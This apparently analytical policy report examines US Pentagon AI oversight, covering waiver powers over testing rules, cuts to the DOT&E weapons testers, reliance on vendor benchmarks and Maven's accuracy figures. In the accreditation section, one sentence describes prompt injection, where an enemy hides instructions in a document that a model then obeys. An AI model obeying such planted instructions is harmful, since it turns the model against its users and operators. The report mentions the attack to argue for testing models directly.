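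Kane and Chaudhry suggest creating a separate pace-setting project for workforce, computing, data and evaluation, led by someone from the Responsible AI Division. This could help a lot with staffing and authority, because Michael would see every month how many engineers the project had hired and cleared. But it would add little independence, since the leader would still answer to the people delivering the other projects, so Kane and Chaudhry also want part of the testing done outside the Pentagon.

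### Whether the January strategy caused the shortage

The January strategy can't have caused most of these problems, and it didn't cause the Working Council's lapse either. The inspector general found unclear roles in 2024, and most of the known departures were in 2025. GAO's staffing count came only a month after the strategy. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Hegseth also cut DOT&E's staff roughly in half in May 2025.

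The staff cuts of 2025 are a more plausible explanation for the seven vacancies. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the department lost about 10% of its civilian workforce that year and didn't consistently analyze the effects. A 10% cut, spread evenly, would take one person from an office of ten, so the cuts could explain seven vacancies only if small technical offices lost a far larger share of their staff than the rest of the department.

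There is some evidence that agencies outside the Pentagon were losing similar staff at the same time. Nextgov's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements* (2026) describes a survey of 189 chief data officers and other data leaders across the government. About 40% had lost six or more employees in 2025, and the share of chief data officers with more than ten staff fell from 28% to 14%.

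But it's unclear whether the division ever filled all ten posts. The Pentagon authorised them in 2023, and a single count from February 2026 can't show which of the vacant posts were ever filled. If the CDAO had filled only four by the end of 2024, the 2025 cuts would account for one vacancy and the previous administration would be responsible for the other six.

The wider push for speed, which began before the January memorandum, probably contributed to the staff shortage. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A month later Feinberg moved the CDAO, and wrote that the move "directly" implemented the plan's order to drive adoption. The move led to a restructuring, during which CDAO officials expected to leave the vacancies unfilled. The restructuring explains why the posts stayed empty better than it explains why they were empty to begin with. The office might also have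 left them unfilled anyway and used the restructuring as an excuse.

The office's weakness may also have shaped the strategy. An office with three staff, an outdated charter and a new chief every year was badly placed to argue for more testing while Hegseth's advisers were drafting the strategy, although there is no public evidence that it tried. Slow progress may have contributed to both the departures and the strategy. Michael says that good people left because the CDAO wasn't delivering, and Hegseth responded to slow delivery by ordering everyone to speed up. The inspector general thought that undefined roles might be holding back the adoption of AI, so the confusion that weakened oversight may also have contributed to the impatience behind the strategy.

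### What the strategy could have changed since

Since January 2026, the strategy could have made the shortage worse even if no staff left. It brings in more models and more frequent updates for the same few people to assess. It also requires the CDAO to bring all AI policy into line with Hegseth's memorandum, which could take up the time of staff who would otherwise work on the Pathway. Finally, it directs the department to "re-focus" the CDAO on what the pace-setting projects need, so a manager with money for one new employee would probably hire an engineer for Agent Network before an ethicist.

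This is plausible, but so far it's mostly an inference from incentives. The one reported loss of staff since January was attributed instead to the resignation programme and the return-to-office order.

Monthly staff numbers for each part of the CDAO since 2023 would be the best test. All its teams face the same competition from private industry and the same wait for clearances, so comparing them would largely control for these causes. Suppose the teams for the pace-setting projects had 40% of their posts filled in January 2026 and 80% by December, while the Responsible AI Division stayed at 30%. That would be strong evidence that the CDAO could hire when it wanted to and that the strategy had given oversight a lower priority. If staffing had stayed flat in both groups, pay and the earlier cuts would be more likely explanations.

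The hiring plans that components submitted in March would also help if they list testers separately from developers. So would a record of any posts or people that the CDAO moved from Responsible AI to the pace-setting projects, and interviews with those who left.

The Pentagon has little incentive to publish any of this, and information about the office may be getting scarcer. Trump recently had the CDAO renamed the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). On 24 November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts were urging the Pentagon to tell the public more about the SIO, as the CDAO used to do.

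## Which safeguards can be waived

Firm rules can partly make up for a weak oversight office. If a law forbids the Army to field an untested weapon, the Responsible AI Division doesn't have to persuade the Army to test it. But the Pentagon, not Congress, wrote most of the detailed rules on military AI, and in January 2026 Hegseth created a board that can waive them.

### What Hegseth meant by a barrier

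Hegseth does not define "barrier" in the Department of War memorandum, where he also uses the word "blockers". He describes bureaucratic barriers to AI as "vestiges" of older technology and older ways of fighting. He wants to eliminate blockers to data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

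It is unclear whether Hegseth wanted to remove whatever delays tests, such as a queue for a test range, or regarded testing itself as the delay. "Blockers to data sharing" suggests that he wanted more of the things on his list, whereas "other policies that inhibit" suggests that those things are the problem. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 law article, supports the second reading, arguing that the strategy labels testing and security approval as blockers and so turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception".

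Hegseth was clearer about security approvals. He wants "reciprocity", meaning that one component accepts an approval another has already given. This avoids repeated work but keeps the original check. He offered no similar shortcut for testing, so the board has to decide how much testing is too much. He did tell officials to approach "risk tradeoffs" as if the country were at war.

The board cannot waive requirements set by an act of Congress. Officials can set these aside only if the act itself allows it. The Secretary's office can withdraw the Pentagon's own directives, instructions and guidance, because it issued them or delegated the job of issuing them.

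Many checks rest partly on law and partly on executive-branch policy. Congress requires agencies to protect their information systems, for example, but the security approval for software (its "authority to operate") comes mostly from policy. The board can't excuse a program from the security law, but it might let the program skip some of the steps the department normally takes to comply.

The sensible reading of "non-statutory" is that the board can waive only what Hegseth could waive himself, because he can't give it a power he doesn't have. Read literally, the term would also cover requirements that come from outside the Pentagon, such as government-wide regulations, orders from the President, and the parts of the law of war that rest on custom.

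### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth told Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, to set up the board and have it meet monthly. The board can grant waivers and "escalate blockers for immediate resolution", so it could take a statutory obstacle to Michael's superiors, who could ask Congress to change the law. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* says the waiver power covers any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Almost every check slows delivery a little, so the board could waive almost any check that isn't required by statute.

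Hegseth didn't name the board's members or tell it what evidence to demand, how long a waiver lasts, or whether the people who run a check can argue for keeping it. He also didn't tell the board to publish its decisions, and by early December 2026 no waiver appeared to have become public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any waivers have cancelled safety tests or only removed duplicate forms.

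A board like this could help oversight. If slow approvals are keeping Responsible AI tools off the Marine Corps's secret networks, the board could let them on next month. Waivers can also be more honest than the alternative, which is often a team quietly ignoring a rule it finds pointless. With a waiver, a senior official at least decides to accept the risk, and investigators can review that decision later if someone recorded it.

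The board may mostly hear arguments for granting waivers. A project leader who asks for one knows exactly how many days a test will add, but nobody can say when the accident it prevents would have happened. Michael also has his own reasons to want the pace-setting projects to move. Giving a tester a seat on the board would help, and so would an expiry date on each waiver.

### How firmly each safeguard is fixed

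The Pentagon's safeguards differ greatly in legal force. From the firmest to the loosest, they are roughly:

| Safeguard | Who can change it | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, through treaties and long practice | No |
| Statutes, including those on operational testing and information security | Congress | No, unless the statute allows it |
| Presidential memoranda | The President | Almost certainly not |
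| Department directives, such as 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Apparently yes |
| Guidance, such as the Pathway and the Responsible AI Toolkit | The department's leaders and the CDAO | Yes, but teams can often ignore it anyway |

Directive 3000.09 is the hardest safeguard to classify because it already has its own waiver, which lets the Deputy Secretary skip the senior reviews. A lawyer could argue that this specific procedure still governs, and that Hegseth's general sentence about blockers doesn't give Michael's board a power the directive reserves for Michael's superior. But Hegseth outranks the Deputy Secretary, wrote after the directive was issued, and made no exception for weapons. To be careful, the board could send such cases to the Deputy Secretary.

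The bottom row needs no board. The Working Council's meetings lapsed in late 2024 without any waiver.

The safeguards that nobody can waive are also the most general. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to take precautions, but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate for target-recognition software or the number of test images needed to measure it. The Pentagon would normally put such details in directives and guidance, which can be waived. A commander needs the checks in those documents to know whether he is meeting his legal obligations.

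### A new version of a target-recognition model

Suppose the Army has a small armed drone with software that picks out armored vehicles in video. An operator confirms each target before the drone attacks, so the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. Version 4 of the software finds 85% of armored vehicles and mistakes 3% of civilian trucks for them. The vendor now offers version 5, which finds 95% of armored vehicles. The vendor hasn't measured its error rate on civilian trucks, which has risen to 9%.

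For every 1,000 trucks the drone sees, version 4 wrongly marks 30 and version 5 wrongly marks 90. If operators catch nine out of ten of these errors, the number of trucks attacked rises from three to nine. The update is better at its main job but three times as dangerous to truck drivers. The Army will find this out before the first strike only if somebody tests for it.

The checks on version 5 would be these:

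| Check | Where it comes from | Could the board remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor hands over its test results | The contract | No need: the Army can leave this out |
| Security approval | Security law and executive-branch policy | Partly |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | Guidance | No need: it is voluntary |
| New tests after a change to the weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Yes |
| Testing of some kind | Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | No |
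| Operational test before full production | Statute | No, but it probably doesn't apply |
| Legal review | Department directives | Yes |
| Two reviews by senior officials | Directive 3000.09 | No need: the drone is exempt |
| Operator training | Directive 3000.09 | Yes |
| Commander's duty to protect civilians | Law of war | No |

The board could waive the new tests, which are the check most likely to catch the problem with trucks. The statute on operational testing is much firmer, but it is aimed at major weapons programs before full production. It would probably not cover a software update to a small drone already in service.

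The board could apparently waive the legal review of new weapons, though not the law that the reviewers apply. The United States hasn't joined the treaty that expressly requires states to conduct such reviews, so the requirement comes mainly from the Pentagon's own directives.

If the board waived everything it could, version 5 would still need some security clearance and some testing, and its users would still have to obey the law of war. But the Army could meet the testing requirement by spending an afternoon testing the software on the vendor's own pictures, which might not include any trucks. The commander would still have a legal duty to avoid hitting trucks, but he would not know that the new software had made this harder.

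That is the worst case, and there is no evidence that the board has done anything like it. An official who waived a weapon's legal review would be at serious personal risk if the weapon then killed civilians. The board is more likely to trim safeguards than to waive them. Even if it would never cancel the tests, it might well cut them from 25 days to five.

It may not have to do even that. Suppose the security approval takes 20 days, the new tests 25 and the legal review ten. Done one after another, they take 55 days. Hegseth's target for newly released models is 30 days, though it would apply here only if version 5 were publicly released. If the security staff and the testers work at the same time and the lawyers start when the tests are finished, the total falls to 35. If the lawyers then review only what has changed and finish in five days, the Army meets the target without any waivers.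 But the Pentagon's oversight offices lack the staff to do several jobs at once.

### What Trump ordered in June

President Trump changed the picture on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, and rests on four "pillars":

- Adoption: agencies remove "unnecessary barriers" and make the most advanced models widely available "without delay".
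- Adaptation: they use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, suited to its intended use, and build or customise their own where commercial products won't do.
- Assurance: AI has to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it rigorously. No company or adversary may be able to switch off, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
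- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

The third pillar matters most for waivers. Hegseth had listed testing as a place to look for blockers. Five months later, Trump ordered both testing and faster adoption in the same document, and a board under the Secretary can't waive the President's orders. The word "unnecessary" also allows the argument that some barriers are necessary.

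Trump's definitions are fairly demanding. A robust system maintains its performance under varied conditions, including ones outside its intended use. A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct, so the officials in GAO's survey who didn't know about monitoring would have to find out. But Trump set no error rates, sample sizes or minimum test periods, so the board could still waive most of the detail.

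The ban on unapproved changes would help in the imaginary case above, because the vendor couldn't quietly install version 5 on the Army's drones. But a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault would also have to persuade the department before shutting the software down.

Outsiders can't enforce the memorandum's requirements. Trump included the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can claim in court, and he made the work subject to available funds. If the Pentagon tested too little, only the President or Congress could correct that.

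#### The rules Trump repealed

The memorandum also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) "and associated guidance". President Biden issued NSM-25 in October 2024, with a framework that listed prohibited uses of AI and minimum checks for high-impact ones. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents the repeal as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

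Trump repealed the previous policy on governing AI in national security systems with immediate effect, and gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new one. The new policy is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Even if the officials met the deadline, there was a gap of up to three months between the two policies, and it is unclear whether they met it.

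*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the promises on constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service". The criticism is fair about enforcement, since the passage on rights mostly directs agencies to obey laws that already bind them. It would be less fair to the testing requirement, which gives officials something to cite in a dispute with the board.

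#### Ending contracts

Trump told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars. After the dispute with Anthropic, the obvious target is a vendor that insists on its own limits on use. But the pillars include reliability, so an agency could also use the clause against a company whose models keep failing their tests.

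An agency head can make exceptions, for instance for urgent operations or testing. Under Trump's conditions, no exception may last longer than a year, and the agency head must personally report each one in writing to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. Hegseth's memorandum sets no such conditions for the Barrier Removal Board, so on paper an official needs more documentation to keep buying from an out-of-favour company than to skip a test on a weapon.

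The 30-day target for deploying new models is Hegseth's, so the Pentagon could relax it without asking the President. Some commentary wrongly attributes it to Trump's memorandum, which mentions 30 days only as the limit for reporting these exceptions. Trump gave agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they can take on new models rapidly.

#### Standard testing methods

The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The Pentagon's share of the work goes through the director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence and protecting secret networks, rather than the CDAO or the weapons testers at DOT&E.

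Common methods would make it harder to pass off a short trial on the vendor's own images as a test. They would also save time by letting one component rely on another's results. However, common methods don't by themselves set a passing score, and because of the National Security Agency's expertise, the work may focus on hacking and tampering more than on ordinary errors such as mistaking trucks for tanks. White House officials review the methods first, and publication follows only "where appropriate", so the public may never see some of them.

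### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

Trump also gave Hegseth until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of it every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending on 24 July, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published one. It could have circulated a draft internally, but it put the 2023 version on its website and would probably do the same with a new one. Until a new version appears, the 2023 rules apply.

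Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned clients that the update to the directive might radically change the American approach to AI in war. Trump's instructions don't make clear which direction that change would take. He wants "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and a directive that fits all four pillars, which include speed and reliability.

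Much depends on what the new version of the directive counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the drone or missile is no longer all that matters, because software now combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. It recommends that the directive treat this software as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security calls for tighter definitions but not a complete rewrite. It points out that people use "autonomous weapon" for quite different things, and that confusing them can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

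CSIS's proposal would greatly affect a project like Agent Network, whose agents suggest targets but don't fire weapons. If the directive covered these agents, they could need the same senior reviews as an autonomous weapon. Reviewers would have more work, and approval might take longer than the 30 days Hegseth allows for a new model. If the directive left them out, a commander could get hundreds of suggested targets from software that no senior official had reviewed, although an operator would still have to approve each strike.

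The revision could also clarify whether the Barrier Removal Board has any power over weapons. One sentence reserving all waivers for the Deputy Secretary would settle this. An annual review makes a safeguard easier to keep up to date but also easier to weaken, and a company that takes four years to develop a weapon might have to work under four versions of the rules.

### What Congress has fixed

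The board cannot waive a safeguard that Congress writes into law. Congress writes such safeguards mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly law that sets policy for the Pentagon. Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued his strategy. Goss records in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* that the Senate passed it by 77 votes to 20 and the House by 312 to 112.

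Democrats in Congress shared the impatience behind Hegseth's January strategy. The House Armed Services Committee Minority's *Summary for the Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), written for the committee's Democrats, states that weapons programs take too long and calls for less red tape.

But the act also created duties that bear on oversight. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper by Courtney, lists three as binding: security frameworks for AI, teams drawn from several offices to assess AI models, and AI sandboxes. These sandboxes are isolated computing environments where people can try out a model without endangering live systems, unlike the CDAO's policy "sandboxes". GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* found that nearly all the AI provisions in the earlier drafts remained in the final act. Many of them set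 up groups to write frameworks, standards and strategies.

The board can't abolish the assessment teams or the sandboxes, but this protection is limited. A team can assess a model without having the power to stop it. The Pentagon can also fail to carry out a statute without waiving it, as it did with the overdue governance subcommittee. Congress can respond with hearings or by withholding money, but both take time.

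#### The bill for fiscal year 2027

The next defense act could do much more. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the senior reviews of Directive 3000.09 into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The board would then have no power to waive them. The draft would also:

- require weapons with autonomous functions to let a human supervise, step in or take manual control
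- require records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets
- set criteria for testing, with DOT&E responsible for making sure that systems work in realistic conditions
- create a store of data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The collection of incident reports may be the most useful of these safeguards for the imaginary drone. If three units each noticed that version 5 had marked a few trucks as tanks, each might assume it was bad luck. Someone who saw all three reports would know to look for a fault, and the target records would help them find it.

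The draft wouldn't stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and didn't adopt a proposal to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. Most of the language came from two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's base text. It also borrows from a bill that Senator Mark Kelly co-wrote. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his aim as keeping humans in charge of lethal force.

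The draft keeps the directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds features that a weapon must have. If Congress copied the existing review process with all its exemptions, semi-autonomous drones would still be exempt from the senior reviews. Autonomous weapons could also skip those reviews in an emergency if Congress kept the Deputy Secretary's waiver.

There is also a reasonable case against putting too much detail into law. If Congress had fixed testing methods for AI in 2020, testers in 2026 might be stuck with procedures that don't suit chatbots or agents. Congress could instead require tests, name the officials who can waive them, and leave the methods to the department. It could also require a report on each waiver, which would cost very little.

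The bill was still unfinished on 18 September, when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, described its status. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor in a vote of 50 to 46, so the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the committee's text, and any provision in that text could be dropped. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which may make lawmakers keener to put the rules into law.

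#### GAO's suggestion to Congress

Two of GAO's earlier recommendations on AI have been open for years, so in October GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry them out. Bot Mutiny reports that they concern the AI workforce and collaboration on AI, so they probably call for the missing guidance on components' roles and for identifying the department's AI staff.

An order from Congress would make a request the Pentagon has already accepted a legal duty, preferably with a deadline. The Pentagon already expects to finish both tasks by spring 2027, so the order would mainly protect against another delay. The guidance on roles might matter more than it sounds, since a component can hardly object to waiving a check if nobody has established that it was responsible for that check.

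GAO made the suggestion in mid-October, which was late for the 2027 act because the House had already passed its defense bill and the Senate committee had finished its own. The suggestion covers only the older recommendations. Even if Congress followed it fully, no law would require the Working Council to meet or the CDAO to fill the seven empty posts.

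## Whether the Pentagon can test what it deploys

Even if nobody could waive a test, the Pentagon would still need testers and a method that works. It can test AI well when it tries, as an Army corps did with the Maven targeting system. But it has no office able to do the same for every general-purpose model it gets from vendors, and Hegseth has cut the office that evaluates weapons. The newest public accuracy figure for Maven dates from 2024, two years before the military used the system to help choose targets in Iran.

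### Security approval and accuracy

To get security approval, known as accreditation or authority to operate, a project team describes its software, the data it handles and the networks it connects to. The team then adds security controls, such as encryption and limits on who can log in, and an assessor checks that they work. A senior official then weighs the remaining risk to the network and grants or refuses approval.

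None of this establishes whether the software is any good at its job. That takes capability evaluation, which means finding out whether a system does what the vendor claims, under which conditions, and how it fails. For a model that looks for warships in satellite images, it might go like this:

1. Testers define success, for instance finding 95% of warships while marking no more than one fishing boat in 100 as a warship.
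2. They collect images whose contents they know and which the vendor has never seen.
3. They run the model and count the warships it misses separately from the fishing boats it wrongly marks.
4. They repeat the test with clouds, rough seas and decoys.
5. They give the same images to human analysts, to see whether the model does better or worse than people.
6. They watch operators use the model at the pace of a real operation, because people may catch its mistakes or wave them through.
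7. They do it all again when the vendor changes the model.

Security and accuracy require separate tests, because a model that passes every security check could still mistake every fishing boat for a warship, and a very accurate model could have a flaw that lets an enemy read the images.

Accreditation is currently the slower process. Kane and Chaudhry report that one approval can take 12 to 18 months. Assessors examine a fixed version of the software, so the vendor has often replaced a model before it is approved. In a mid-2026 survey of decision-makers in the department, nobody reported an approval in under six months, which fits the nearly seven months that ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil. Congress has told the services to accept one another's approvals, but doing so often still means repeating the whole review.

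Kane and Chaudhry want provisional accreditation to become the default for AI models that change often. Security staff would let the software onto the network early and monitor it continuously, as already happens for other programs under the department's Software Fast Track initiative. This would save months without removing any accuracy tests. They support the change only if capability evaluation remains a separate, independent check, however fast accreditation becomes.

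Speeding up accreditation could still hurt testing a little. A slow approval gives testers months to learn how a model behaves, even if nobody planned it that way. If approval takes three weeks, they need to have their tests ready when the model arrives. Some weaknesses also affect both security and performance. In a "prompt injection", for example, an enemy hides instructions in a document, and a model that reads the document obeys them. A network scan won't find this weakness, so somebody has to test the model itself.

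### Models that change every few weeks

The Pentagon traditionally tests a system before fielding it and then uses it for years. This made some sense for older AI, which does one task and stays the same until somebody retrains it. A general-purpose model may both summarise intelligence and write code, and being good at one doesn't make it good at the other. The vendor may also replace the model before testers have finished, and they then have to check the new version too.

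Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may well do better, but the range is so wide that a buyer can't assume one company's model is reliable because a competitor's is.

How much testing fits into Hegseth's 30 days depends mostly on what testers have prepared in advance. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong less than 1% of the time at a task, they need about 300 examples, even if it makes no mistakes (the rule of thumb is three divided by the error rate). Testing 20 tasks under five sets of conditions each would take 30,000 examples. If an expert needs five minutes to establish the right answer to each one, the answer key alone takes 2,500 hours, or 15 people working full-time for the 30 days. Testers could reuse the test on the next version in perhaps a day, as long as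 the vendor hasn't seen the answers.

Thirty days is enough to rerun existing tests and look for new weaknesses, but not to build a large test from scratch or find out whether operators still check a model's work after using it for two months. The department could release a new model on day 30 for the tasks it has tests for and hold it back from the others, starting with targeting.

The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, already does something similar for chatbots. Its officials run a set of performance tests on leading models and compare the results over time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). One reason is to learn whether a new version is worth its often much higher price.

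The Pentagon's weapons-testing policies still need updating. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for revising them, including repeated rounds of testing and earlier involvement of testers. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. It had acted on none by 12 August 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

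### Cuts to the independent weapons testers

DOT&E, the office that independently evaluates the Pentagon's weapons, is the obvious candidate to check the AI in them. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, and had it report directly to the Secretary and to Congress. The services have their own test teams, but these belong to the organisations that want the weapons.

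On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office and allowed seven days to carry them out. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, and Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) give the numbers:

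| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, then 45 by January 2026 |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |

Descriptions of the cut to the office's staff range from about half to three-quarters, partly because they start from different totals. Going from 126 posts to 30 is a 76% cut, but many of those posts were vacant. The office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time, and going from 82 civilians to 30 is a 63% cut.

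The shorter list of programs partly offset the loss of staff. The office had 3.2 programs per civilian before the cut and 5.8 just after it. The ratio is 3.8 if it has filled all 45 posts. DOT&E had ordinary reasons to remove some of the 92 programs, such as cancellations, mergers and finished tests.

These averages understate the loss. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. They told the auditors about gaps in electronic warfare expertise in particular. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the raw test data, and staff couldn't access those data for about two months. One of the two directorates that disappeared had handled emerging technologies, so its staff probably included people who knew about AI.

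DOT&E oversees even less of what the Pentagon buys through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips many of the usual steps in buying a weapon. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, or about 14%, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The law doesn't explicitly put these efforts under DOT&E, and the office's staff warned that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for ordinary programs. The services' own teams may still test the 95 or so efforts that DOT&E doesn't oversee.

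GAO's audit made no formal recommendations for the department to accept or reject, and the department sent only technical comments in response. As of May 2026, the department hadn't delivered a report that Congress wanted on how the cuts had affected testing. According to the letter from Congress, DOT&E's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website by 31 July.

There is a case for the cuts. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and although it identified a greater risk of flawed weapons reaching troops, it did not identify a case of this happening. Hegseth has openly acknowledged the trade-off, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are also in danger when a useful weapon arrives late. This is a reasonable argument for testing faster or accepting more uncertainty,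 but a weaker one for cutting the staff who can judge how much uncertainty there is.

Even at full strength, DOT&E would not have been able to test chatbots adequately. Its job is testing weapons, and Kane and Chaudhry write that it hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. They conclude that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. They seem right about scale, though the department does have some smaller testing efforts, such as the Army's Project Linchpin, which pays for test and evaluation services as part of its shared AI infrastructure.

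### Relying on the vendor's word

The department therefore depends heavily on benchmarks vendors supply, as Kane and Chaudhry describe. These benchmarks have some value, because a vendor knows its model better than anyone else and could lose the next contract by making a false claim. But the vendor picks the questions and decides which scores to publish, and it usually can't test on the secret data the military will use.

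As a remedy, the White House budget office recommends that agencies start testing before they award a contract, using their own data. These data should closely resemble the data the system will handle in use, and agencies should keep them from the vendor. GAO repeats these recommendations in its April 2026 audit of AI purchases.

GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including four purchases by the Pentagon, and interviewed officials at a fifth agency, the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI. Commerce's standards institute told the auditors that well-defined, universal tests don't yet exist because AI services vary so much. Hiring more testers would only partly solve the problem, since they would have to invent many of their methods.

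Officials said the department first funded Maven, one of the four Pentagon purchases, without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then discovered that they couldn't hold vendors to account for work the contracts didn't specify. They now write performance requirements for the models into follow-on contracts, and they have given several vendors small contracts to try out their products before buying more.

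Other buyers may repeat the mistake, because none of the four agencies systematically records what it learns. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, officials noticed that a model for assessing storm damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but didn't record these limitations for colleagues elsewhere. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require its officials to collect such lessons, and the department agreed.

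The Pathway assigned the CDAO to develop a toolkit that would have helped with all this by giving buyers standard contract clauses on testing and monitoring. In September 2025, more than three years after the Pathway came out, the toolkit was still in development. Completing it may be among the 29 tasks unfinished in April 2026.

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at places such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already does classified evaluations. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 called for a sandbox and an evaluation team that could do some of this work, but Kane and Chaudhry report that both deadlines passed with neither in place.

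### What is known about Maven's accuracy

Maven is the best-documented case of the Pentagon testing AI for combat. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, maps the objects Maven detects alongside other intelligence, suggests which aircraft or missile could strike them, and passes the order along. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a further layer of language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered the system moved to the CDAO, so the office that writes guidance on testing AI now also runs the department's main targeting software.

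The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how soldiers, software developers and testers worked through the whole process together, from finding a practice target to firing live rounds at it. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so users soon tried each new version. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse because the weather had changed, the developers improved it quickly.

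This is close to the fast feedback that Hegseth wants, and testing made it possible. The corps had people who knew what was really on the range and could see when the software was wrong. Its cycle was also three times as long as the 30 days in the January strategy, even though the system was built around one job.

Kane and Chaudhry report that in the corps's evaluations as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These are the most frequently quoted figures, and they appear to come from an early 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson. CSIS says that performance has since improved dramatically "by all accounts", but it gives no new accuracy figure, and no newer comparison with analysts seems to be public.

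The old figures are also hard to interpret, because a system can be right 60% of the time in different senses. A system that finds 60 of 100 tanks and never marks anything else misses many tanks but is quite safe. A system that marks 100 objects as tanks and is wrong about 40 of them could get people killed. For the same reason, one can't draw a trend by comparing the 2024 figure with results from the first Maven algorithms. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that those algorithms were wrong in more than half of their detections. That figure concerns false alarms, and the 2024 one may not.

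Maven could still be useful despite the accuracy gap in 2024. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. An analyst who is right 84% of the time but looks at one image in 100 will find far fewer tanks than software that is right 60% of the time and scans them all. The Pentagon says that Maven searches the images and analysts check what it finds, which is a sensible arrangement but works only if the analysts have enough time.

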